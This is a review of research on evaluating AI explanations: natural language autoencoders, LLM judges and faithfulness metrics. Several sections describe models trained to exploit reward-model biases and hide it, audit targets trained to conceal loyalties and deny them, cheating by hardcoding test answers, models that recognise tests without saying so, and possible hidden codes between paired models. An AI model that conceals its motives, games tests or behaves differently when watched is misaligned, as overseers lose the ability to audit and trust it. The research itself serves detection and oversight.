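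2. The first copy, the *verbaliser*, gets a fixed prompt asking for an explanation, with the activation inserted where a token's numbers would normally go. It writes four or five short passages.
3. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only those passages and outputs a new list of numbers.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its list closer to the original, and rewards the verbaliser for passages that make this possible.

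The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the texts. They asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in the text, and they concede that this introduces unknown biases. This first stage gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. A penalty for drifting from the initial writing style helps keep the descriptions readable, since the reconstruction score doesn't require readability.

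In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written the next line. The researchers changed the references to rabbits into references to mice, rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. About half the time, this changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house". The description therefore had some connection to what the model wrote next, though some of the altered lines were odd.

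### Does better reconstruction mean better descriptions?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran five tests where they could predict what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three models, but some gains were small. For example, the score for Opus 4.6 on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%.

Longer training can make descriptions worse at recovering some information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Every test score improved over the first 100 rounds. By round 500, the descriptions had become better at revealing a secret word the model had learned to conceal, but worse at naming the method behind a mental calculation or the period a book was written in. Reconstruction improved throughout. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser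 may have replaced the lost information with details that contributed more to reconstruction.

The verbaliser might also infer the text the model was reading and comment on that, so its description would contain nothing specific to the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five of their tests. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) had raised this objection to earlier methods, after finding that a model given only the text matched or beat them on some datasets.

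Later experiments partly answer this question. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used three versions of one model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. The same verbaliser described each version's activations differently on the same prompt, so the text alone can't explain the descriptions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered the secret word for most such models by describing the difference between their activations and those of the original model. Bazzani and Mossing also found that Qwen3-8B guessed a blogger's age or an essayist's native language more accurately from the descriptions than from the texts.

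### Hidden codes and false details

A verbaliser and reconstructor trained together could develop a private code, in which word choice or order carries information that a human reader misses. In early runs without the summary stage, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the finished NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording.

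A bigger problem is that Opus 4.6's NLA sometimes described phrases and names that weren't in the text. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, claims about general topics were right about 64% of the time, but claims about specific quotes or numbers were right only 24% of the time. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were true. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for repeated themes.

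In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) measured how little a false detail affects reconstruction, using a released NLA for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The reconstructor gave a closer match from the original description than from a description of another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a copy with a single false claim, the original gave the closer match in 60.2% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. In one such copy, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". The false claims increased the reconstruction error (the angle between the rebuilt and original activations) by an average of 0.06 degrees, while light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

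The experiment covered only 35 conversations, and its 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%. It also assumed the original descriptions were true, which they may not have been. All the altered claims were about the conversation, so a reader could have caught them by checking the transcript. A false claim about what the model was planning would be much harder to catch, and Denamganaï didn't test any.

The result fits an argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026). Successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but the description may still be wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, "turn left at the bank" can get a driver to the right corner even if the building is now a café.

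Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which a language-model judge rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The method can't directly correct claims about the model's reasoning, because the judge can't check them.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

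Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves differently in real use. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they could also suspect one without saying so. To look for such suspicion in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens in each response. They counted a response as aware if any description indicated that the model thought it was being evaluated. A language model did the grading and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

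By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports a rate of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% on real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

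These percentages depend heavily on the rule that one description is enough to count a response as aware. If each description had a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, about 5% of responses would count as aware. The rule can also miss real cases. On a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the NLA found awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. The researchers therefore use the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

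No one can observe that belief directly, so they checked whether the measure moved as expected in three comparisons:

- It was generally higher on evaluations than in real use.
- It rose on all six evaluations tried when they shifted the model's activations towards those produced by a prompt saying it was being tested, and fell when they shifted them the other way.
- It was equal or lower on all 11 evaluations whose prompts Claude had rewritten to seem more realistic, though several of the differences were within noise.

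Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation representing artificial wording or benchmark formatting would change in the same way, even if the model had no belief about being tested. The second comparison partly addresses this objection, because the shift came from matched prompts that differed in whether they mentioned testing. But the shift may only have added the idea of a test to the activations, which the NLA then described.

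The evidence is stronger where researchers could check a specific cause. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum, but Opus reported 491. The descriptions suggested that Opus had already worked out the answer while reading the question, and a separate method that traces the influence of internal features supported this.

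### Finding a hidden motive

In an *auditing game*, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and test whether an investigator can identify it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an earlier game. Its training data included fictional research on 52 biases shared by reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. The investigator, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model was aware that its odd habits exploited known biases in reward models.

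Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when those agents had other interpretability tools. NLAs also helped when agents could search all the training data, but not when they could search only the part that contained the fictional research, where a simple search worked well. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

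The researchers had help that a real auditor might lack. They trained this NLA on a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias, and descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models. They also changed an earlier grading rubric to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, calibrated it on 22 reports they had graded by hand, and then kept it fixed for all the runs.

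A game with one target can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 targets for *AuditBench* from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained each target to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia, and to deny having it. Each behaviour has four versions, because they taught it in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and trained the denial in two ways. An agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The table gives some of the results.

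| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Shifting activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second language model to generate many varied prompts and didn't examine the target model's internals. Without the second model, they did no better than ordinary chat. AuditBench predates NLAs, but it included SAEs and activation oracles (language models that answer questions about activations). On targets that had learned from documents and received the weaker training in denial, the five tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets with the stronger training, they lowered it by nearly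 four points.

### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

How researchers train a behaviour into a model affects how easily interpretability tools can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that versions of a model showed the habit about equally often, but the tools still found it much more easily in some versions than in others. Habits were often harder to find when the researchers built them into the model's original training than when they added them afterwards, which is the usual method. This suggests that tests using the usual method overstate how well the tools work.

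Crude training can also make a behaviour harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of these models and found that those that had kept more of their general knowledge were easier to read with the logit lens, a tool that converts activations directly into likely words (correlation 0.76). A tool's success on planted behaviours could therefore overstate or understate how well it would work on natural ones.

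*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested the tools on natural behaviours instead. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a function that takes two numbers called "max" and "min", and got its range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the numbers "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30. The researchers collected 1,294 proposed prompt changes like this one and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which would alter Gemma's behaviour. None of the tools tested (NLAs, activation oracles and SAEs) improved on predictions made from the transcript alone.

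Their explanation is that a planted behaviour often shows up as an out-of-place concept, such as a secret word absent from the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt already, and the investigator needs to know which part mattered. The NLA's descriptions explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. An investigator could explain all of these natural behaviours by editing the prompt, so the result is weaker evidence about unspoken suspicions or motives.

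### Does the explanation deserve the credit?

An audit's success rate measures the agent and the tool together. In AuditBench, agents often failed to use good evidence. One set of target models cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to tests. The SAE pointed to features for competitive programming, but the agents still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this failure to use evidence the *tool-to-agent gap*. Because of it, a failed audit doesn't show that the explanation was uninformative.

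A capable investigator may also need little help to find the cause of a behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 about four behaviours from the NLA research, but not their causes, and asked for five possible explanations. For every behaviour and model, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Opus 4.1's first guess about the unexpected Russian replies was right in nine of ten attempts. The NLA's descriptions may still have made the right guess seem more likely, but these cases don't show that it found causes an investigator would have overlooked.

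The hidden-motive game is better evidence because it compares the same agent with and without an NLA. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the target, so it had learned from the same fictional research. Its description of a chocolate recipe as exploiting a reward-model bias may have come from that earlier learning instead of the activation. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to uncover the motive, but it matters if the description is meant to explain that particular response. To test this, one could give the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writing a chocolate recipe. If it still mentioned reward models, the idea would have come from the verbaliser.

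## Can a language model replace people in judging explanations?

An explanation that helps an auditing agent may be useless to a doctor or a loan applicant. The tests covered so far mostly check explanations against the model, and few measure whether people can understand an explanation or make better decisions with it. Researchers have traditionally asked people to judge this, and some now ask a language model instead.

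### What human studies measure

In a human study, researchers may ask participants whether an explanation is clear and satisfying, quiz them on how the model works, or record what they do with the model's advice. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey, distinguishes over-reliance (following the AI when it is wrong) from under-reliance (ignoring it when it is right). Measuring either requires recording participants' decisions, but most of the studies surveyed measured trust with questionnaires.

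In questionnaires, people can favour the less useful explanation. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, asked people whether photographed meals exceeded a given fat content. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time and explained it by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. Most participants (65%) said they trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients. But when the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% with ingredients. In a second experiment, participants had to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own. Most preferred similar meals, but participants were equally accurate with both kinds of explanation. Testing how well people predict an AI's answers (simulatability) may therefore not show which explanation leads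 to better decisions.

Human studies are also slow and expensive. A study with 3,000 ratings of short commonsense answers cost $1,000 in *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025). Specialists are harder to recruit. Of 25 studies covered in *Exploring the Applications of Explainability in Wearable Data Analytics*, only five tested how users perceived the explanations, and these lasted from under four minutes to six months.

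The results of user studies are hard to combine because researchers measure different things. Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, found that 77 user studies measured 30 qualities, with no consensus on which ones matter.

Many researchers skip human studies. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and could confirm that 128 (0.7%) had tested explanations with people. The true share is probably higher, because they searched only titles and abstracts for such tests. An earlier survey they cite put the share at one in five among 300 conference papers. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't report the number of participants, and many tested little more than whether participants found the explanation "explainable".

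### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge is a language model that rates or compares explanations in place of a person. The evaluator gives it the task, the model's output, the explanation and a list of criteria. The prompt may also assign a role, such as a manager or an engineer, because managers and engineers need different things from an explanation. The judge scores each explanation on a fixed scale, or reads two explanations of the same output and picks the better one. Pairwise comparison doesn't require defining what a score such as 5 out of 7 means, but it takes more calls. Ten explanations make 45 pairs, or 90 calls if the judge compares each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the explanation shown first.

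Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-ARENA*, used GPT-5.4 to score explanations from five methods:

- SHAP
- LIME
- DiCE, which lists changes to the input that would change the output
- partial dependence plots, which show how predictions vary with one feature
- permutation importance, which measures how much performance falls when one feature's values are shuffled

The study used an LLM to judge explanations of small classifiers and regression models for tabular data, so it did not test explanations of LLMs. The data covered breast cancer, telephone customers and California house prices, along with many synthetic datasets. GPT-5.4 took the role of a machine-learning developer, data scientist, manager or end user.

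In one prompt, GPT-5.4 had to play an end user with no technical background. The prompt included a prediction that a customer had a 90% chance of staying with a telephone company, followed by three sets of changes that would reverse the prediction. One set added online backup and paperless billing and raised the customer's total charges from 221 to 8,285. GPT-5.4 had to score the explanation from 1 to 7 on eight criteria and justify each score in one sentence.

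GPT-5.4 gave 138,016 scores in the study. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also paid each of 48 people £6.50 for 48 ratings. At that rate, one human rating for every GPT-5.4 score would have cost nearly £19,000.

Among the methods, SHAP scored highest for faithfulness, DiCE for actionability (how well the explanation supports a next step) and permutation importance for simplicity. When GPT-5.4 played the role of an end user, it scored simplicity 1.84 points lower on average than when it played a developer.

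### How far did people agree?

The 48 participants rated explanations of a single telephone-customer case. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the average human ratings with GPT-5.4's average ratings for four text explanations on all eight criteria, which gave 32 pairs. The rank correlation was 0.69, and the two averages differed by 0.87 points on the seven-point scale.

This correlation pools the criteria, so it overstates how well GPT-5.4 could choose between explanations. It would rise if GPT-5.4 and the participants both scored clarity higher than actionability, even if they disagreed about which explanation was clearest. The table shows agreement separately for six of the criteria.

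| Criterion | GPT-5.4's average score in the whole study | Rank correlation with people, four explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 5.03 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 5.70 | 0.39 |
| Overall interpretability | 4.82 | 0.63 |
| Faithfulness | 4.23 | 0.80 |
| Transparency | 3.03 | 1.00 |
| Actionability | 2.89 | −0.89 |

On actionability, GPT-5.4 ranked the explanations in nearly the opposite order to people. But two random rankings of four items match perfectly one time in 24, so none of these correlations is strong evidence. The comparison also averaged GPT-5.4's scores over all four assigned roles, so it doesn't show whether the model's "end user" scores resembled those of actual end users.

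Another judge might have produced different rankings. When Claude Opus 4.7 scored the same text explanations, the correlation between its scores and GPT-5.4's ranged from 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the criterion. For overall interpretability, a smaller Mistral model's scores had a correlation of 0.18 with GPT-5.4's and about zero with Claude's. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using LLM judges to screen large numbers of explanations and to decide where human studies are needed.

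Agreement between model judges and people varies just as much in other studies. For explanations of image classifications, *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) reports correlations with human annotators of 0.92 for conciseness and 0.90 for comprehensibility. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) found that, on 24 explanations of software failures, judges agreed well with people about causes and fixes but less about brevity, on which people also disagreed with one another. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) compared three judges' ratings of self-explanations with a user study and found no significant correlation. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), judges' agreement with a legal expert was at best fair, and was measured on only 30 court documents.

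Even a high correlation with people's ratings can be misleading. An LLM judge that always scored two points above people would correlate perfectly with them but still pass many explanations that they would fail. People and LLMs may also share a bias. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) found that both rated longer explanations higher, with a correlation between length and rating of 0.46 for people and 0.51 for LLMs. If the extra length added nothing useful, their agreement would only show that both had made the same mistake.

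### Checking a written account of SHAP values

Some properties of a written explanation can be checked without anyone's opinion. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, had language models turn tables of SHAP values into short narratives for non-experts. A second language model then extracted three claims about each feature from the narrative: its rank, its sign (whether it raised or lowered the predicted probability) and its value. The score for each kind of claim is

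agreement = claims that match the table / claims extracted

One table explained a prediction that a football team would win a man-of-the-match award. The team's two goals had a SHAP value of +0.134, and its eight attempts at goal had a SHAP value of −0.051. A narrative that said the eight attempts helped would give the right number of attempts but the wrong sign for their effect. If its other three signs were right, sign agreement would be 3/4.

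The extraction was reliable. It flagged all 60 narratives that the researchers generated from scrambled tables and wrongly flagged only 1 of 53 correct narratives written by people. Language models from 2024 got at least 96% of the signs and 82% of the ranks right.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues scored style and plausibility separately, and these scores missed serious errors. The researchers reversed the order and signs in the SHAP tables, so that an accurate narrative might have to say that scoring goals hurt the team's chances. The models writing the narratives gave the original, more sensible sign in 15% to 31% of cases. Yet similarity to human-written narratives, measured on a scale where 1 is identical, fell by only about 0.01. A second score measured how unlikely the reasons in each narrative were according to a language model. This score should have risen when the tables made no sense,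 but it fell for two of the four models.

A judge that rewards common sense could miss the same errors. The table check catches them, but it only tests whether the narrative matches the SHAP values. If those values misrepresent the classifier, a narrative that matches them will too.

### Why the text alone can't establish faithfulness

Suppose two lenders' models reject the same applicant, one because of her income and the other because of her postcode. In both cases, the explanation given is that her income is too low. A judge that reads only the application, the decision and the explanation gets identical text in both cases, so it can't tell which explanation is faithful. It can only rate how plausible they are, however capable it is.

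In XAI-Arena, GPT-5.4 scored explanations for faithfulness, meaning how closely they reflected the model's real reasoning, without having access to the model. It did see the name of the explanation method, so it may have scored SHAP highly because of SHAP's reputation. Relabelling LIME's output as SHAP's would show how much the name matters. For SHAP and LIME, the faithfulness scores correlated at −0.13 with a removal test and at 0.75 with a measure of stability. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that the 0.75 correlation may partly reflect SHAP being both more stable and more highly rated than LIME. Agreement with the human participants doesn't validate the faithfulness scores, because the participants couldn't examine the model either.

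Some judging prompts explicitly count plausibility as faithfulness. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025), the judge gives an explanation up to 4 of 10 faithfulness points for describing a plausible internal reason for the output. A language model can still help test faithfulness by predicting the explained model's behaviour or a feature's activity, because the evaluator can then compare the predictions with the actual behaviour or activity.

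### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether explanations help people notice mistakes. High-school graduates judged a DeepSeek model's answers to science and mathematics problems that were mostly too hard for them to solve. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers. Of the five groups of 25 people, four each saw a different kind of explanation, and the fifth saw only the answers.

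| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and reasoning make people accept answers, right or wrong. Their figures only partly support this, because acceptance rose much more for right answers than for wrong ones. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so even the 11-point difference between one-sided and two-sided arguments in how often people accepted wrong answers could be due to chance.

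In 83% of cases, participants said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the model's own reasoning. But a different model had written the argument afterwards, so it was not an account of how the first model reached its answer.

LLM judges can be easier to persuade than people. Palta and colleagues asked people and 17 language models, the newest from early 2025, to rate the plausibility of answers on a five-point scale. Supporting arguments written by GPT-4o raised people's ratings of wrong answers by about 0.45 points and the models' ratings by 0.82 to 1.03 points. Such arguments lowered people's ratings of right answers but raised the models'. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt it.

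Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found a similar effect in 14 models that judged answers to questions about images. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7% with an ordinary justification. They also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. To find out whether they had become worse at telling right from wrong or just more willing to accept, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

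discriminability = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

criterion = ½ [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

Here z converts a proportion to the matching point on a standard bell curve. With the average rates above, discriminability barely changes, from 0.54 to 0.61, while the criterion falls from −0.46 to −0.84, meaning the judges became more lenient. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the judges also accepted more right answers, which offset most of the extra mistakes. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

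### Judges that favour their own text

Palta and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models can recognise their own writing and rate it above other models' writing. This matters when a model judges its own explanations or those of a closely related model. Evaluators can choose a judge from another company, as *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) did.

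Part of the bias may come from cues about who the author is. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints whose writing style gave no clue to their source. With the source hidden, the models no longer favoured their own choices. When a set was labelled as their own, they scored it higher, even if the label was false. Hiding the author's name is therefore worthwhile, but a judge may still recognise the author of an ordinary explanation by its style.

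### Measuring whether an explanation is useful

Herrewijnen and colleagues want evaluators to test *actionability* as well, meaning whether an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act on them. In their view, actionability depends on faithfulness and can't replace it. A rejected loan applicant who is told that her income was too low might take a second job. But if the model actually relied on her postcode, she could be rejected again. A faithful explanation may not help her either, for example if it lists hundreds of attribution scores that she can't interpret.

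Herrewijnen and colleagues propose comparing people's decisions with and without explanations, measuring accuracy, confidence, time, workload and how often people wrongly override the AI. When an LLM presents several viewpoints to a group, evaluators could measure whether the group considers more arguments and makes better decisions. Herrewijnen and colleagues haven't run such studies. They also want plausibility ratings to account for expertise, since a doctor may spot a flaw in an explanation that convinces a patient.

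A useful experiment would need participants like the intended users, realistic decisions and enough wrong outputs to reveal over-reliance. It would also need to be larger than many current studies. Each group would have to judge about 310 wrong answers to give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point difference like the one in Palod and colleagues' study. That would take nearly 80 people per group judging four answers each, or more if each person's own responses tend to be similar.

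Rerunning the model with a higher income can show whether advice to earn more would have led to approval, but learning whether applicants understand the advice and can follow it requires a study with them.

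## How can a metric be checked when the true explanation is unknown?

When two faithfulness metrics rank the same explanations in opposite orders, comparing the metrics with each other can't show which one is wrong. Researchers need cases where independent evidence shows which explanation is better. Ordinary use of an LLM rarely provides these cases, so researchers construct them by changing the facts a model works from, generating text from known causes, or running the same evaluation on a network that has learned nothing.

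### Models edited to give the same answer for different reasons

*Diagnosticity* is how often a metric scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. Chan, Kong and Liang introduced it in 2022 for feature attribution, where random scores can serve as the unfaithful explanation. Random words can't do the same job for a written explanation, so Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, proposed a version called Causal Diagnosticity:

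1. Take a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?"
2. Edit one copy of a model so that it treats Rihanna as a researcher, and another so that it treats her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no.
3. Write an explanation to match each copy: she is a researcher, not a singer, or she is a lawyer, not a singer.
4. Score both explanations on the first copy. A good metric gives the "researcher" explanation the higher score.

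The other tasks follow the same plan. In object counting, one copy treats an apple as a fruit and a dog as an animal, while the other treats the apple as an animal and the dog as a fruit. Both give the answer two when asked how many fruits are in a list of apple, dog and grape. Two more tasks use analogies between capital cities and questions that take several steps of reasoning.

The edit is usually simple. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava put a false statement in the prompt and told the model to use it, so the "edited model" is an ordinary model with an altered prompt.

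They tested simulatability, CC-SHAP and the four ways of corrupting a chain of thought that Lanham and colleagues used. For the corruption tests, they measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell, instead of only whether the answer changed. CC-SHAP appears twice in the table because it works on both chains of thought and explanations written after the answer. Each cell gives the diagnosticity for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, then for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

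| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing reasoning with dots | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.56, 0.81 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Cutting reasoning short | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.53, 0.86 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.59, 0.64 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.43 | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.49 |
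| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.47 | 0.44, 0.66 |
| Simulatability | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |

A metric that assigned scores at random would get 0.5. Replacing the reasoning with dots was the only metric that did significantly better than this for both models on all four tasks. The analogy column deserves little weight because Zaman and Srivastava found that the edits often failed on that task, probably because they contradicted well-known facts about capital cities.

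### What a tie means

Simulatability's scores look like those of a metric that ranks pairs at random, but a metric can also get 0.5 in another way. The original formula for diagnosticity counts only the pairs in which the faithful explanation scores strictly higher, so a tie counts as a failure. Suppose a yes-or-no metric ties on 976 of 1,000 pairs, ranks 13 correctly and gets 11 wrong. Its diagnosticity is 0.013, which makes it look almost always wrong even though most of its failures were ties. A metric that tied every time would score 0.000. The formula also makes 0.5 an unfair baseline, because a metric that tied equally often and ranked the other 24 pairs at random would be expected to score 0.012.

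Zaman and Srivastava therefore give half a point for a tie:

diagnosticity = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × ties) / all pairs

The metric in the example now scores 0.501. Counting each tie as half correct makes 0.5 the right baseline for any uninformative metric, however often it ties, but the score still doesn't show the share of ties. Out of 1,000 pairs, a metric that ties on 900, ranks 90 correctly and gets 10 wrong scores 0.54. A metric that never ties and ranks 540 correctly gets the same score. The first is right on 90% of the pairs it ranks, and the second on 54%. Reporting the share of ties would distinguish the two metrics.

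Simulatability's result is probably due to ties. A small Llama model reads each explanation and guesses the answer, and the metric records whether the guess is right. Both explanations in a pair argue for the same answer, so the small model will usually make the same guess from either, giving both the same score. The result is therefore little evidence about tests like the one by Mayne and colleagues, where the explanation has to help predict the answer to a different question.

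The same problem affects yes-or-no versions of the corruption tests. When Zaman and Srivastava recorded only whether Qwen's answer changed, the test that replaces the reasoning with dots scored 0.50 on fact-checking, compared with 0.83 when they used the model's confidence.

### Why did the dots do so well?

In the main experiment, Zaman and Srivastava replaced every character of the explanation with three dots. They also tried replacing the whole explanation with a single set of three dots, and diagnosticity on fact-checking rose to 0.95 for Qwen and 0.93 for Gemma. The arithmetic of this version shows what it measures. An explanation's score is

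confidence after reading the explanation − confidence after reading the dots

Both explanations become the same dots, so the second term is identical for both if they lead to the same answer. The metric then picks whichever explanation leaves the model more confident. In the prompt, Rihanna is a researcher, so an explanation that calls her a lawyer contradicts it, which may be enough to lower the model's confidence. A metric can therefore pass this test by detecting a contradiction with the prompt, whether or not the model relied on the explanation.

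Zaman and Srivastava ran a check on their edits that supports the same conclusion. They measured *perplexity*, which is how unexpected a text is to a model, and expected it to be lower for the faithful explanation. On fact-checking, it was lower in nearly every pair. Perplexity would therefore score close to 1 as a faithfulness metric on that task and beat everything in the table, even though it measures only how expected the words are.

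The dots' lead also depends on the experimental setup. The next table shows the metric's diagnosticity for Qwen 2.5 models under different conditions, excluding the unreliable analogy task.

| Condition | Fact-checking | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, new facts in the prompt | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 7B, new facts edited into the parameters | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| 7B, explanations written by the model | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
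| 7B, trained to follow instructions | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 32B, trained to follow instructions | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 72B, trained to follow instructions | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

Editing the parameters worked badly for fact-checking, so the score of 0.50 there was to be expected. On counting, the edits were more reliable than facts in the prompt, yet the metric still fell to chance. Zaman and Srivastava report that the editing method made no significant difference outside fact-checking, but this drop is consistent with the suspicion that the metric works only when the fact is in the prompt. The result for explanations written by the model is harder to interpret because, on counting, they often failed to reflect the edit, and then neither explanation in the pair was clearly the faithful one.

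None of the four metrics tested at 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters showed a consistent trend with model size. Paraphrasing scored 0.12 on counting with the 32-billion-parameter model, so it picked the unfaithful explanation in most pairs, but it scored 0.76 on fact-checking with the largest model.

Small details of a metric can also affect its results. Truncating an explanation normally means keeping the first third of its characters. In one example, the explanation that Satchel Paige "professionally plays the sport hurling, not baseball" became "Satchel Paige profess". The model's confidence that he didn't play baseball fell from 0.96 to 0.05, although the prompt still stated that he played hurling. The broken word seems to have caused much of the drop, as it can in removal tests.

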